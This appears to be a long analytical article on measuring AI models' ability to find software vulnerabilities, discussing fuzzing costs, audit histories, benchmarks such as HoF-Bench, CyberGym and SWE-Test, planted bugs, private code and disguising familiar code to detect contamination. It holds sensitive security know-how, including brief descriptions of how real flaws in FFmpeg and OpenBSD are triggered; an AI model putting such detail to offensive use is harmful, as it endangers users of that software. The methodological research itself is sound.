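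Research on how long vulnerabilities survive also suggests that searching removes some flaws faster than others. Rescorla's model assumes that people are equally likely to find any of the remaining flaws next. Under that assumption, a half-life of 2.6 years would give a flaw about a 1 in 1,300 chance of surviving for 27 years, the age of a flaw that Mythos Preview found in OpenBSD. One survivor is weak evidence, especially since 2.6 years is a lower bound, but it fits the more plausible view that people find easy flaws quickly while hard ones can last for decades.

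### The rising cost of fuzzing

Böhme and Falk's 2020 paper on fuzzing refers in its title to the "exponential cost of vulnerability discovery". A small calculation shows how such a cost can arise. Imagine a fuzzer that tries 1,000 random inputs per second on a program with 25 flaws. Five of the flaws are triggered by one input in ten million, five by one in a hundred million, and so on:

| Share of inputs that trigger the flaw | Average time to trigger it | Flaws found by then, roughly |
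|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 million | 2.8 hours | 5 |
| 1 in 100 million | 28 hours | 10 |
| 1 in 1 billion | 12 days | 15 |
| 1 in 10 billion | 116 days | 20 |
| 1 in 100 billion | 3.2 years | 25 |

Each additional five flaws take ten times as long to find as the previous five. Real fuzzers learn from earlier inputs and real flaws aren't spread so neatly, but the pattern still means that evaluators should put years of fuzzing on a logarithmic scale, as they do with exposure. In this example, going from one year of fuzzing to two makes about as much difference as going from five to ten, whereas a linear scale would give the tenth year the same weight as the first.

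A flaw that is nearly impossible to find by fuzzing may be much easier to find by reading the code. Carlini and colleagues describe a 16-year-old vulnerability in FFmpeg, a video library fuzzed so heavily that whole papers discuss how to do it. FFmpeg records which section of a video frame each block of pixels belongs to, and uses the number 65,535 to mean "none". A frame with 65,536 sections therefore makes the program confuse a real section with an empty one and write outside its memory. Ordinary videos have only a handful of sections per frame, so a fuzzer that makes random changes to them is very unlikely to produce such a file. Someone reading the code who notices the number can work out the problem. Long fuzzing therefore shows that few flaws remain that are easy for a fuzzer to find, but a language model may easily find others.

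### Measures an evaluator can use

No single figure captures a project's audit history, but several are available for most well-known projects:

| Measure | Where to find it | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Years of continuous fuzzing | The date the project joined OSS-Fuzz | Code that the fuzzers never reach, and private fuzzing |
| Code coverage | Reports on which lines the fuzzers execute | Whether they tried the values that trigger a flaw |
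| Bounty payments | Public bounty pages | Unpaid work and searches that found nothing |
| Published audits | Auditors' reports | Private audits, and often how deep the search went |
| Past CVEs | The public CVE list | Whether a high count reflects bad code or much searching |
| Age of the code | The project's version history | Whether anybody examined it |

The FFmpeg flaw shows the limit of code coverage, because fuzzers could execute the faulty lines millions of times without creating a frame with enough sections to trigger it. Years of fuzzing are also a limited measure, since they show how long people have looked for flaws and the score depends on how many they removed. In 2021 developers had fixed 71% of a large set of OSS-Fuzz bugs within 90 days, according to figures collected by Lbath and colleagues.

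Bounty payments can fall while scrutiny rises. Curl ended its bounty in January 2026, but later that year its lead developer described receiving many high-quality reports. Past CVEs can also miss an entire audit. OpenBSD's developers fixed many flaws before version 2.2 without reporting them, so vulnerability databases barely cover the period when they searched most intensively.

The age of a project can differ greatly from the age of its code. After seven and a half years of development, at least 61% of OpenBSD's lines were unchanged from the first version that Ozment and Schechter studied. This figure is conservative because their software counted a line as new even if somebody had only renamed a variable in it.

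Any of these measures would be more useful if it covered the component that contains the flaw as well as the whole project, because fuzzers and auditors concentrate on some parts of a program. It would also need to cover the right period. For a search of current code, that period runs up to the day of the test. For a benchmark of known flaws, it is better to measure the searching done between the flaw's introduction and its discovery. A flaw that survived ten years of fuzzing is probably harder to find than one reported within a month, even if both come from the same project.

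An evaluator could also address unrecorded effort by running the same fuzzer for the same amount of time on every project and counting the distinct crashes. This would estimate how many flaws a fuzzer could still easily find. A fuzzer has no training data, so unlike another language model, it would not find more flaws in familiar projects. The results would still depend on how well someone had adapted the fuzzer to each project.

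A project's audit history now also includes AI searches. By May 2026, Anthropic had scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects with Mythos Preview. As developers fix those flaws, later models could score lower on the current versions of the projects even if they are no less skilled. The effect may be modest for now. By November, developers had fixed 629 of the 5,087 flaws Anthropic had reported to them, according to Lbath and colleagues.

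### HoF-Bench and the difficulty of C

Simecek, Babayeva and colleagues measured how much harder it is to find flaws in some projects than in others. They work for or with AISLE, a company that sells AI vulnerability detection and lists 287 CVEs found by its own system in a public "Hall of Fame". *HoF-Bench* (Simecek, Babayeva and colleagues, 2026) tests whether cheaper models can find 95 of these flaws again. They come from eight projects:

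- **C:** the cryptography libraries OpenSSL and GnuTLS, the Apache httpd web server, and curl.
- **PHP:** the medical records system OpenEMR, the computer-imaging tool FOGProject, and pearweb, which runs a website for PHP packages.
- **JavaScript:** the task board WeKan.

For each flaw, the model receives a version of the project that still contains it, along with the names of one to seven files to inspect, including the vulnerable one. The files total a median of 911 lines. The model doesn't receive the CVE identifier, the fix or a description of the flaw. In half the runs, it first writes a short briefing on what the code does and where an attacker could reach it. It then reports up to five suspected flaws, which go through three rounds of review and a final decision to weed out the weak ones.

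A larger model, GPT-5.6 terra, judges the surviving reports without being told which model wrote them. A report counts only if it identifies the same code path, root cause, attack condition and security impact as the CVE. The ten models tested were open-weight or small, inexpensive versions of commercial models. Each model attempted every flaw four times with the briefing and four times without it, for a total of 7,600 runs.

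The best model, GPT-5.6 luna, found 65 of the 95 flaws (68%) in four attempts. The worst, Mistral Small 4, found at most 38. Four attempts found 12 to 20 more flaws per model than one did, so an evaluator who ran each model once would underestimate all of them. The briefing made little difference, raising the overall success rate from 51.9% to 54.1%. The differences between languages were much larger:

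| Language | Flaws | Median model | Best model | Missed by all ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JavaScript | 24 | 81% | 100% | 0 |
| PHP | 26 | 63% | 73% | 2 |
| C | 45 | 31% | 62% | 9 |

These figures are for four attempts with the briefing. The pattern also appears among flaws in authentication or in checks on what users may do, which all three languages had. Of the ten models, an average of 8.1 found each such flaw in JavaScript, 5.8 in PHP and 3.0 in C. So different types of flaw don't explain the pattern, even though C has more memory errors and PHP has more flaws that allow database attacks.

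The four C projects also have more code to inspect, and people have reviewed them more heavily, so the results don't establish that models are worse at C. Flaws in larger files were harder to find, with a rank correlation of −0.47 between file size and success overall and −0.53 within C. Size seems to matter even when the language is the same, but the larger C files may also come from the more heavily reviewed projects. Because WeKan is the only JavaScript project, its score could reflect the language, its size, its audit history or its developers' habits. To separate these explanations, a benchmark would need obscure, unaudited C programs and heavily audited programs in PHP and JavaScript.

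Simecek and colleagues speculate that the evidence for a flaw in a web application is usually visible in the supplied files, while flaws in C often depend on changes that many separate function calls have made to the program's state. This explanation is plausible.

Models have probably seen far more of OpenSSL and curl than of pearweb or FOGProject, so a plot of these results against exposure would show models doing worse on familiar software. The formula for the crude slope can produce this reversal when auditing lowers the model's success more than familiarity raises it. Familiarity could still have helped with the C flaws, since the models might have found even fewer without it.

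Other features of the benchmark limit how far its results generalise. It names the files to inspect, so it doesn't test whether a model can find the right part of a large program, which is one of the main things familiarity might help with. AISLE's system had already found every flaw in the benchmark, so flaws that are hard for AI in general are probably under-represented. The CVEs are public, and Simecek and colleagues say they can't exclude contamination. The judge comes from the same company as several of the models it graded, and no human has checked its decisions. AISLE has published the dataset and the raw results, so outsiders can check the selection and scoring.

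### AI discoveries in heavily audited code

Frontier models have found many flaws that human experts and fuzzers missed. Lbath and colleagues give their highest grade for correctness, "expert in audited code", to systems whose reports are correct as often as an expert's on code that experts and fuzzers have examined for years. The result must also be independently confirmed or include details that outsiders can check. By November 2026, only Mythos Preview had earned this grade.

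The main evidence for the grade is 1,752 reports that Mythos Preview rated high or critical in severity. Six outside security firms assessed most of these reports and Anthropic assessed the rest. They judged 90.6% to be real flaws, and 62.4% to be both real and at least high in severity. The grade does not account for missed flaws, so a model could earn it by finding only one flaw in a hundred, as long as few of its reports were false.

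Some outsiders doubt the figures. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security writer Bruce Schneier called the data "fishy" because developers had patched almost none of the flaws and Anthropic would not release the details. VulnCheck, a company that tracks vulnerabilities, found that Anthropic's public list contained more withdrawn or duplicate reports than fixed flaws. It also noted that only one of the five findings reported in curl was a real vulnerability.

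The low number of fixes is not strong evidence against the reports. Long before language models were finding flaws in large numbers, developers fixed only 26% of the flaws reported by syzbot, an automated fuzzer for the Linux kernel, within 90 days. The curl result is more worrying because curl is among the most heavily audited projects. Five reports are too few to estimate an error rate, but the average of 90.6% covers more than 1,000 projects, and the rate could be much lower in the best-audited ones.

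Public records also show a rise in reports of old flaws. Among flaws whose vulnerable code Lbath and colleagues could date, people reported severe ones at least ten years old 6 to 11 times as often from July to October 2026 as in 2025. Most of this increase came from the general surge in reports, since old flaws' share of the dated records rose by only 6 to 9 percentage points. The researchers could date most flaws in the Linux kernel, but only 2 to 3% of the others. They see no sign so far that the supply of old flaws is running out.

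Carlini and colleagues report that about a thousand runs on OpenBSD, costing under $20,000 in total, produced the 27-year-old flaw and several dozen other findings. An attacker can use the flaw to crash any OpenBSD machine that accepts network connections. It depends on a missing check and an arithmetic overflow that together make a number appear both below one limit and above another. Each error is minor alone, which may be why reviewers missed the combination for so long.

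Contamination cannot explain how a model found unpublished flaws, but familiarity with the software might have helped. OpenBSD and FFmpeg are old, public and widely discussed, and a model familiar with their code could use more of its reasoning on the difficult parts. It might also recognise a mistake that developers of another project had already made and fixed.

A comparison between Anthropic's models suggests that exposure to a project's code is far from enough for a model to attack it well. In an internal test on OSS-Fuzz projects, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 each caused around 250 to 275 crashes in the two mildest categories, while Mythos Preview caused 595. Mythos Preview also took complete control of ten fully patched programs, which neither older model did. All three models had probably read much of the same famous code. Greater skill could explain the gap, but Mythos Preview could also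 have retained more of the code, since stronger models recall rare facts better.

The best evidence that a model can find bugs without being familiar with the software comes from code it is unlikely to have read. According to Anthropic, the internet company Cloudflare used Mythos Preview to search its own critical systems and found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high or critical in severity. Cloudflare publishes some of its software, but presumably much of this code is private. But we can learn little from this count about how much familiarity helps on public projects, because code that few outsiders have searched may contain many more easy bugs.

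## Comparing software the model has seen with software it has not

Cloudflare's 2,000 bugs would be more informative if the same model had also attempted comparable tasks in public software. To measure the effect of familiarity, an evaluator needs two sets of tasks that ideally differ only in what the model saw during training. Researchers have tried private code, flaws disclosed after a model's knowledge cutoff, bugs planted in real projects, and new questions about old programs, but each of these changes something besides the model's exposure.

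### Private code

*Should We Evaluate LLM Based Security Analysis Approaches on Open Source Systems?* (Dozono, Engesser and colleagues, 2025) compares 100 vulnerabilities from open-source Java projects with 35 from Teamscale, a commercial tool for monitoring code quality. Each open-source vulnerability comes from a different project and has a CVE. The Teamscale vulnerabilities have no CVEs, and neither the code nor the bug reports are public, so a model is very unlikely to have seen them. Some of the researchers work for CQSE, which makes Teamscale.

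For each flaw, the researchers gave the model the pre-fix version of every file that the fix changed. The model had to list any vulnerabilities and the methods (named blocks of code) involved in each. A flaw counted as found if at least one report named a method that the fix changed. Reports that named none of those methods counted as false alarms. In the table, recall is the share of flaws the model found, and precision is the share of its reports that were correct.

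| Model | Recall, open source | Recall, private | Precision, open source | Precision, private |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 76% | 57% | 67% | 45% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 74% | 57% | 39% | 26% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 75% | 40% | 46% | 22% |
| o3-mini | 68% | 46% | 62% | 36% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 42% | 26% | 65% | 43% |
| Average | 67% | 45% | 56% | 34% |

Every model did worse on the private code. F1, which combines precision and recall, fell by about 20 percentage points on average, and the drop in precision was statistically significant for four of the five models. All five are now old, and current models might show a larger or smaller gap.

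The task, prompt, scoring and programming language were the same for both sets, but the mix of flaws was not. The researchers sorted the flaws into two broad classes. Access-control flaws let people reach things they shouldn't, and injection flaws let an attacker's input run as code or commands. GPT-4o's recall in each class was:

| Class | Open-source flaws | Recall | Private flaws | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
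| Access control | 46 | 85% | 25 | 52% |
| Injection | 54 | 69% | 10 | 70% |
| All | 100 | 76% | 35 | 57% |

Some of the 19-point gap in overall recall could come from the different mix. To check, an evaluator can calculate what GPT-4o would have scored on open-source flaws if they had come in the same proportions as the private ones:

(25 × 85% + 10 × 69%) / 35 ≈ 80%

The gap therefore widens to about 23 points. GPT-4o was better at access-control flaws in open-source code, and the private set has proportionally more of them, so the different mix had made the gap look smaller. The same adjustment for all five models raises the average recall gap from about 22 points to 24.

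This adjustment assumes that the flaws within each class are comparable. All 46 open-source access-control flaws are path traversals, in which an attacker tricks the program into opening a file outside the permitted folder. The Teamscale flaws have no such detailed labels, so the 25 private access-control flaws may include other kinds, such as missing permission checks. Those could be harder to spot without knowing who is supposed to have access to what. This is a more serious concern because GPT-4o's whole gap comes from access-control flaws. If familiarity were the main cause, one would expect some gap on injection flaws too. But there are only 10 private injection flaws, so a single extra success or failure moves the rate by 10 points. The five models together also did lose an average of 15 points of recall on injection, compared with 28 on access control.

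Precision is harder to interpret than recall. Each task has one recorded flaw, so a report of a different but real flaw counts as a false alarm. If fewer people have searched for flaws in Teamscale than in the open-source projects, its files may contain more unrecorded flaws, and precision would fall even if the model's reports were just as good. On the other hand, CQSE's developers review their code and run automated security checks on it, which may have removed the easy flaws and left harder ones for the model.

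The biggest limitation is that all the private flaws come from one product, Teamscale, written by one team in a fairly consistent style. The 95% confidence interval for GPT-4o's 19-point gap runs from roughly 1 to 37 points, but it accounts only for chance variation among flaws. It doesn't account for differences between Teamscale and other private software, which can't be estimated from a single product. Dozono and colleagues say that Teamscale could be an outlier and present their work as a case study. They also cite an earlier comparison by Ahmed, Bird and colleagues, in which models completed and summarised code. The models performed significantly worse on closed-source C++ than on open-source C++, but their performance on C# did not differ significantly.

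The study is decent evidence that results on public flaws can overstate how well a model will do on private ones. It is much weaker evidence about the effect of familiarity, because using private code removes both the model's familiarity with the project and its memory of the bug reports, so even a perfectly matched comparison would measure only their combined effect. The model may still know something about a private product from its public manuals, which a recall probe could check.

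Private tasks are also hard to share. Dozono and colleagues have not published the Teamscale data, partly because publication would let it into future training sets, but they offer it to individual research groups. The owner of the code must be willing to send it to the companies that run the models, and CQSE had contracts with those companies.

### Flaws disclosed after the knowledge cutoff

A much easier method is to split an existing benchmark by date. If a model solves tasks more often when their flaws became public before its knowledge cutoff than after it, it may be remembering the published reports. Wang and colleagues ran this test on their benchmark, CyberGym, with the four models that had more than 50 tasks after the cutoff. The last column gives an approximate 95% confidence interval for the advantage on older flaws, calculated from their counts.

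| Model | Solved, before cutoff | Solved, after cutoff | p-value | Advantage before cutoff, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 11.9% (169 of 1,419) | 12.5% (11 of 88) | 0.87 | −8 to +7 |
| GPT-4.1 | 9.7% (133 of 1,365) | 5.6% (8 of 142) | 0.13 | 0 to +8 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 7.7% (108 of 1,394) | 8.0% (9 of 113) | 0.86 | −5 to +5 |
| o4-mini | 2.4% (33 of 1,365) | 2.8% (4 of 142) | 0.77 | −3 to +2 |

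A p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the one observed if the true success rates were the same. None of these p-values is below the usual threshold of 0.05, and Wang and colleagues conclude that contamination has limited impact.

That conclusion is too strong, because a test can miss a difference that exists. The results for Claude 3.7 Sonnet are compatible with an advantage of 7 points on older flaws, which would be more than half of its score. GPT-4.1 solved older flaws at nearly twice the rate of newer ones, yet the difference was not statistically significant. To show that contamination hardly matters, an evaluator should decide beforehand how large an effect would matter, then check that the whole confidence interval for the difference lies within that limit. With success rates near 10% and a limit of 3 points, this would take about 530 tasks from after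 the cutoff, even if the observed difference were zero.

The effect of exposure may also look small because the scores are low. If the effect follows an S-shaped curve, as it did for scholarly references, exposure adds few points when a model fails nearly every task. An effect that is small at a 10% success rate could therefore be larger for current models, which solve many more of these tasks.

Tasks from before and after a model's training cutoff also differ in more than whether the model could have read about them. Wang and colleagues took 1,368 of CyberGym's tasks from an existing collection that ends in July 2024 and gathered 139 newer ones themselves, so nearly all of GPT-4.1's tasks after the cutoff must come from the newer batch. If those tasks were easier, that could hide a benefit from memory. The researchers compared the length of the input that triggers each flaw, one sign of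 difficulty, and found similar distributions on both sides of the cutoff.

*CyberGym-E2E* (Shi, Rheem and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test with newer models on a harder task. The agent receives only a project's code and build tools. It must find a flaw, write an input that triggers it, and write a patch that stops the crash without breaking the project's tests.

| Model | Solved, before cutoff | Solved, after cutoff | p-value |
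|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, $10 limit | 19.4% | 18.8% | 1.00 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, no cost limit | 34.2% | 34.8% | 0.89 |
| GPT-5.2, $10 limit | 21.7% | 13.0% | 0.19 |

Shi and colleagues don't give the group sizes, but their percentages and p-values are consistent with about 69 tasks after the cutoff for Opus 4.5 and about 46 for GPT-5.2. With so few tasks, GPT-5.2's true advantage on older flaws could be anywhere from about −2 to +19 percentage points.

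The scoring makes this test even less sensitive. An agent succeeds if it finds and fixes any flaw in the project, but the researchers sorted tasks by the disclosure date of one particular flaw. In the main results for Opus 4.5 with the $10 limit, 19.2% of attempts succeeded, but only 7.6% also fixed the intended flaw. In about 60% of its successes, the agent apparently fixed a different flaw, so the task was sorted by the wrong date. Counting only attempts that fixed the intended flaw would test memory better, but it would leave even fewer successes to compare.

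Dozono and colleagues also split their open-source flaws by date, with 81 CVEs from before 2023 and 19 from 2023 onwards. All five models had a lower F1 score on the newer group. Recall fell from 80% to 58% for GPT-4o and from 73% to 47% for o3-mini, and both drops were statistically significant. Gemini 1.5 Pro's recall was 42% on both groups. The researchers call the results inconclusive, and the choice of dividing line weakens them further. Only one of the 19 newer flaws has a CVE from 2024, so practically all of them were public before the Claude models' cutoffs in April and October 2024. Many were probably also public before the other three models' cutoffs in October or November 2023. The split therefore mostly compares older flaws with newer ones, and models may know less about the newer ones because people had less time to write about them.

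Even a large and well-designed cutoff test would reveal little about the effect of popularity. Suppose a model would solve 20% of tasks in unfamiliar software, and knowing the project adds 10 percentage points. If it knows the projects on both sides of the cutoff equally well, it will score 30% on each. The test will show no difference, even though familiarity accounts for a third of the score. CyberGym's tasks all come from OSS-Fuzz projects, so the tasks on both sides of the cutoff come from the same pool of well-known software.

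The flawed code itself can also predate the cutoff, and probably often does. Wang and colleagues cite a finding that fuzzers take a median of 324 days to reveal vulnerabilities in OSS-Fuzz projects. An evaluator could avoid this by using only projects that began after the cutoff, but new projects differ from curl or OpenSSL in many other ways.

Splitting tasks by training cutoff also stops working as newer models have later cutoffs. The newest vulnerability in CyberGym dates from April 2025 and Opus 4.5's cutoff is May 2025, so the original benchmark has no tasks after that model's cutoff. Shi and colleagues had to add newer tasks to run their test.

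### Bugs planted in real projects

An evaluator can write new flaws instead of waiting for them to appear. The largest example is the AI Cyber Challenge, a competition run by the US defence research agency DARPA from 2023 to 2025. In the final, seven teams' systems combined language models with fuzzers and other tools and searched for bugs for about six days without human help. The organisers inserted flaws into copies of real open-source projects. In DARPA's *AIxCC* (2025), the programme manager said these flaws had "never been seen by any person or LLM before".

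According to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025), the systems together found 54 of the 63 planted flaws (86%) and patched 43 (68%). DARPA originally gave the number of planted flaws as 70 and later corrected it. The systems also found real flaws that nobody had planted. DARPA counted 18 at the time, and *SoK: DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026) later counted 25. The total number of real flaws is unknown, so no one can calculate a success rate for them.

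Planting bugs also removes the effect of earlier audits. Years of searching have failed to find the natural flaws that remain in curl, but no earlier audit could have found a newly planted bug, whether in curl or in an obscure project. Equally difficult bugs planted in famous and obscure software would therefore have the same audit history.

The project itself remains familiar, since the planted flaws were in software such as curl, the network analyser Wireshark and the document library PDFBox. A model that has read the original code might find a planted bug more easily than a natural one. If it remembers a function with a length check and the copy in front of it has none, the missing check will stand out. With a natural bug, the version in the training data usually has the same mistake. Results from planted bugs could therefore overstate how much familiarity helps in ordinary bug hunting,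 though the competition did not test this.

The organisers also modelled most of the planted flaws on past ones, so a model that had seen the original in training might recognise the pattern.

Planted bugs are also hard to make realistic. Zhang, Park and colleagues ran ordinary fuzzing on the projects three times, for up to six hours per test program, and triggered 34 of the 63 flaws (30 of the 40 in C but only 4 of the 23 in Java). OSS-Fuzz would probably have found natural bugs this easy long ago. The organisers made some of the flaws easy on purpose, to test patching. At least three were backdoors marked with the word "flag", as in a capture-the-flag puzzle.

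The competition can't provide a comparison between famous and obscure software. Less familiar medical projects such as Dicoogle and dcm4che were among the targets, but they contained no planted flaws. The scores also depended heavily on whether each team's system kept running. One challenge based on Wireshark needed about a terabyte of disk space and may have disabled two of the leading systems.

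*GraftyVul* (2026) describes a way to make planted bugs more realistic. AI agents take real vulnerabilities supplied by Nullify, a security company, and rebuild them inside open-source projects. Code-similarity tools can then measure how closely each copy matches the original. This could make planting bugs much cheaper than writing them by hand, but it doesn't make the host projects any less familiar to the model.

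Planted bugs are no longer new once someone publishes them. The AI Cyber Challenge's organisers are releasing its tasks to the public, so later models may train on the answers.

### New questions about old programs

An evaluator can leave the software unchanged and ask a question about it that nobody has asked before. In *SWE-Test*, a benchmark from September 2026, the agent gets a program's source code and the location of one branch, and must write an input that makes the program take that branch. A branch is code that runs only under a certain condition, such as when a file is compressed.

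The builders produced the tasks automatically:

1. They ran a fuzzer on each program and recorded which branches its inputs reached.
2. When an input reached a branch that no earlier input had, they saved the branch, the input and the path the program took to get there.
3. They gave the agent the branch as its target and kept the input hidden. The hidden input proves that the task is possible.

This produced 60 tasks in 16 programs. The agent works from the source code alone in one version, and in the other it can also submit trial inputs and get feedback on roughly how close they came to reaching the branch. Qwen3.8-Max did best, reaching 50% of the branches without feedback and 55% with it. Seven models, all running in the Claude Code tool, averaged 19% without feedback and 36% with it.

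Each branch is a line number in a specific build of the program, so there is no published answer to memorise. A public sample file might happen to reach the branch, and the agents had network access, but they would still have to work out which file to use.

Using branches as targets also avoids some problems with known vulnerabilities. A branch can be a target even if no one has found a flaw near it, so the tasks don't depend on who searched the program or what they reported. Developers also don't remove branches after an audit, as they do bugs. An evaluator could therefore run the same fuzzer for the same time on famous and obscure programs and get fairly comparable tasks from each, though differences in the programs' input formats would remain.

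*SWE-Test* does not compare software the models have seen with software they have not, because all its programs with fixed targets come from OSS-Fuzz. Its results by program don't follow popularity in any obvious way. With feedback, the seven models succeeded in 72% of attempts on curl but none on jq, a data-processing tool with nearly as many GitHub stars. They succeeded in 60% of attempts on PHP and 6% on an SQL parser, although models have read a great deal of both languages. But curl's 72% is about what the rate would be if five of the seven models had succeeded on a single task, so these figures may reflect little more than which branches the fuzzer happened to pick.

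The main drawback is that reaching a branch is only part of finding a vulnerability. The agent doesn't have to decide where to look or recognise that the code is unsafe, and familiarity with the software might help with either. In a separate *SWE-Test* mode without fixed targets, agents spend 12 hours trying to reach new code and looking for bugs along the way. Five models found 13 distinct bugs in six of 11 programs. This mode is closer to real bug hunting, but past audits again influence the results.

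The new questions in *VEX-Bench* (2026) are about whether known vulnerabilities in the software supply chain are exploitable, rather than about program inputs. Security experts wrote the answers themselves, and the benchmark's builders removed each project's version history. Agents may search the web for background on a vulnerability, but they won't find the experts' answers there. Prior knowledge of the vulnerability can still help a model a great deal.

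### Choosing a design

| Design | Rules out memorised answers? | Rules out familiarity with the project? | What else changes | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private code | Yes, if the code and reports have stayed private | Yes, apart from public manuals and shared libraries | Developers, types of flaw and audit history | Owners must cooperate, and outsiders can't easily check the results |
| Flaws after the cutoff | Mostly, if the dates are right | No | Age of the flaws and how the builders collected them | Few tasks, which expire with each new model |
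| Planted bugs | Mostly, until publication | No | How natural the bugs are | Expert work to write realistic bugs |
| New questions | Mostly, while the answers stay hidden | No | The skill being tested | Computing time or expert labelling, and less resemblance to real hacking |

A cutoff split is a sensible first step for an evaluator who only wants to check whether a model is reciting bug reports, provided the result has a confidence interval. Measuring familiarity with projects probably requires combining several designs. An evaluator could plant comparable bugs in several famous projects and several private ones, or generate branch targets in both with the same fuzzer settings. Neither group would have published answers, and earlier audits could not have removed the planted bugs. The code would still differ in size, age and style, unless the evaluator used a single famous project and disguised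 its names.

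## Disguising familiar code to measure how much recognition helps

An evaluator can disguise a project by changing its names, layout and wording without changing what the program does. The disguised copy has the same bugs and audit history as the original, so a lower score on the copy suggests that recognising the project had been helping the model. The main problem is that a disguise can also make code harder to understand, which would lower the score even for a model that had never seen the original.

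Chen and colleagues, who ran the staged recall test on SWE-bench Verified, built a tool called SchrodingerRepo to disguise the same 500 tasks. These tasks test software repair, not hacking. The agent reads a bug report about a popular Python project and must change the code so the project's tests pass.

### How SchrodingerRepo disguises a project

The tool makes four changes, which the researchers tested separately and together:

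1. One language model rewords the bug report, and another checks that the new version leaves out nothing the agent needs.
2. A program replaces the project's own names for files, classes, functions and variables. It splits each name into words and always replaces a given word in the same way. Django's `QuerySet` becomes `LedgerSuite`, for example, and "Query" becomes "Ledger" in other names too. Names from Python itself and from outside libraries stay the same.
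3. The tool shuffles the functions and classes within the files that the real fix changes, without moving anything ahead of code it needs in order to load.
4. A language model rewrites the code around the bug so that it looks different but behaves the same, bug included.

Renaming does not touch the files themselves. The tool translates everything the agent reads into the new names and translates the agent's commands back.

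The researchers ran each project's test suite on the shuffled and rewritten code. They kept a version only if previously passing tests still passed and the tests that expose the bug still failed. People also inspected 100 random examples of each kind of change. For renaming, the researchers relied on these inspections and on rules limiting what the translator could alter. This check is weaker, which matters because a translation error could make an agent's command fail and lower its score for reasons unrelated to memory.

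| Model | Original | Renamed only | All four changes | Total change, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 44.6% | 37.2% | 36.2% | −8.4 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 46.8% | 40.4% | 35.6% | −11.2 |
| DeepSeek-v4-Flash | 72.8% | 66.8% | 66.8% | −6.0 |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite (300 tasks) | 56.7% | | 42.3% | −14.4 |

The disguised scores are averages over three runs, each with a different version of the disguise. Renaming alone lowered DeepSeek's score as much as all four changes together, and it accounted for most of the drop for the two GPT models. Rewording the bug report lowered DeepSeek's score by 2 points and didn't change the GPT models' scores, so an evaluator who only paraphrased the tasks would have missed nearly all of the effect.

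Gemini attempted only the 300 tasks with the strongest signs of leakage. Its larger loss may be due more to that selection than to the model. On the full benchmark, the losses range from 6.0 to 11.2 points.

The agents also took about twice as many actions on disguised code. GPT-5.4-mini went from 11 actions per task to 20, and DeepSeek from 46 to 100. For both models, 82% to 84% of the extra actions were exploration, which includes moving around the project, searching, reading files and running small experiments. This fits the idea that familiarity helps an agent mainly by helping it know where to look.

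One example is the Django task mentioned earlier, in which Django overwrites a programmer's `get_FOO_display()` method. With the original names, the agent searched Django's database code for methods of that form, found the faulty file immediately and finished in 37 actions. With the names disguised, it had to list directories, search source and test files, and set up a small reproduction of the bug, and it took 217 actions to reach the same fix. The limit was 250, so agents may have failed some other tasks only because they ran out of actions, and the drop might be smaller with a higher limit.

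The disguise had less effect when agents only had to answer questions about code. On 144 questions about three other projects, GPT-5.4-mini's average score fell from 70.4 to 65.7. DeepSeek's fell from 73.0 to 72.4, though it took 43% more actions.

### The control on newer tasks

If the disguise only makes code harder to read, it should also lower a model's performance on tasks that cannot have been in its training data. Chen and colleagues tested this with GPT-5.4-mini on 110 repair tasks created after the model's release.

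| Tasks | Original | Disguised | Change, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 familiar tasks | 46.8% | 35.6% | −11.2 |
| 110 newer tasks | 17.27% | 17.27% | 0 |

Subtracting the second change from the first removes any harm that the disguise does to both groups equally:

(35.6 − 46.8) − (17.27 − 17.27) = −11.2 points

At face value, this means the whole loss on familiar tasks came from removing recognition. Chen and colleagues conclude that the disguise does not make the tasks harder to solve.

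But the model solved only 19 of the 110 newer tasks (17.27%). On the familiar tasks, it lost 11.2 / 46.8 = 24% of its successes, and the same proportional loss on the newer tasks would be four or five of the 19. Suppose the disguise caused the model to fail four newer tasks that it had solved before, and to solve four that it had failed. The total would be unchanged, but the 95% confidence interval for the change would extend about 5.5 tasks in either direction, so the result would be compatible with a true loss of four or five. Averaging over several runs would narrow the interval somewhat, but probably not enough to confidently rule out such a loss.

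There is little reason to expect the disguise to lower scores by the same number of percentage points on both sets of tasks, because the starting scores are 47% and 17%. The control would be more informative if the losses were equal, since a loss of 11.2 points on the newer tasks would have meant failing 12 of the 19, which is very unlikely given the data. If scores instead follow an S-shaped curve, as they did for scholarly references, an equivalent shift would mean failing about six, which is close to the edge of the interval. If outcomes changed at the same rate in a larger test, an evaluator would need more than 300 newer tasks for an 80% chance of detecting a 24% loss.

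Even a larger sample would leave some doubt about what the disguise removed. The newer tasks cannot have been in the model's training data, but some come from widely used projects that are much older than the model. As with cutoff splits, the model could be familiar with the project but not the bug. If familiarity with a project helps a model solve tasks, the disguise should have lowered its score on those projects too. An unchanged score therefore fits better with the disguise mainly preventing contamination, meaning recall of particular bug reports and fixes. Familiarity also seems to have played some part, because the disguise increased the agent's number of actions on the newer tasks by 8% overall, and Chen and colleagues report that the extra effort was greater in the older, more popular projects.

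### Names carry meaning as well as identity

In Django, a `QuerySet` holds the results of a database query. A programmer who has never used Django could guess roughly that from the name, but might take `LedgerSuite` for accounting software. In the Django task, the agent working on the disguised code searched for code related to "display" and eventually found it under the name `render_%s_label`. Such a mismatch would probably slow down any reader, even one who knew nothing about Django.

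To see how much the choice of names matters, Shen, Xi and colleagues (2026), in *On the Lexical Superstition of Large Language Models for Code Comprehension*, gave models the same code with several kinds of names. They used similar words, placeholders such as `func0` and `var1`, and names taken from an unrelated piece of code. GPT-4o-mini, now an old model, got these results:

| Task | Original names | Similar words | Placeholders | Unrelated names |
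|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decide whether a description fits the code | 88.3% | 84.7% | 79.7% | 67.9% |
| Complete a function | 88.2% | 76.4% | 83.9% | 73.2% |
| Identify a variable's type | 82.6% | | 79.5% | 84.9% |

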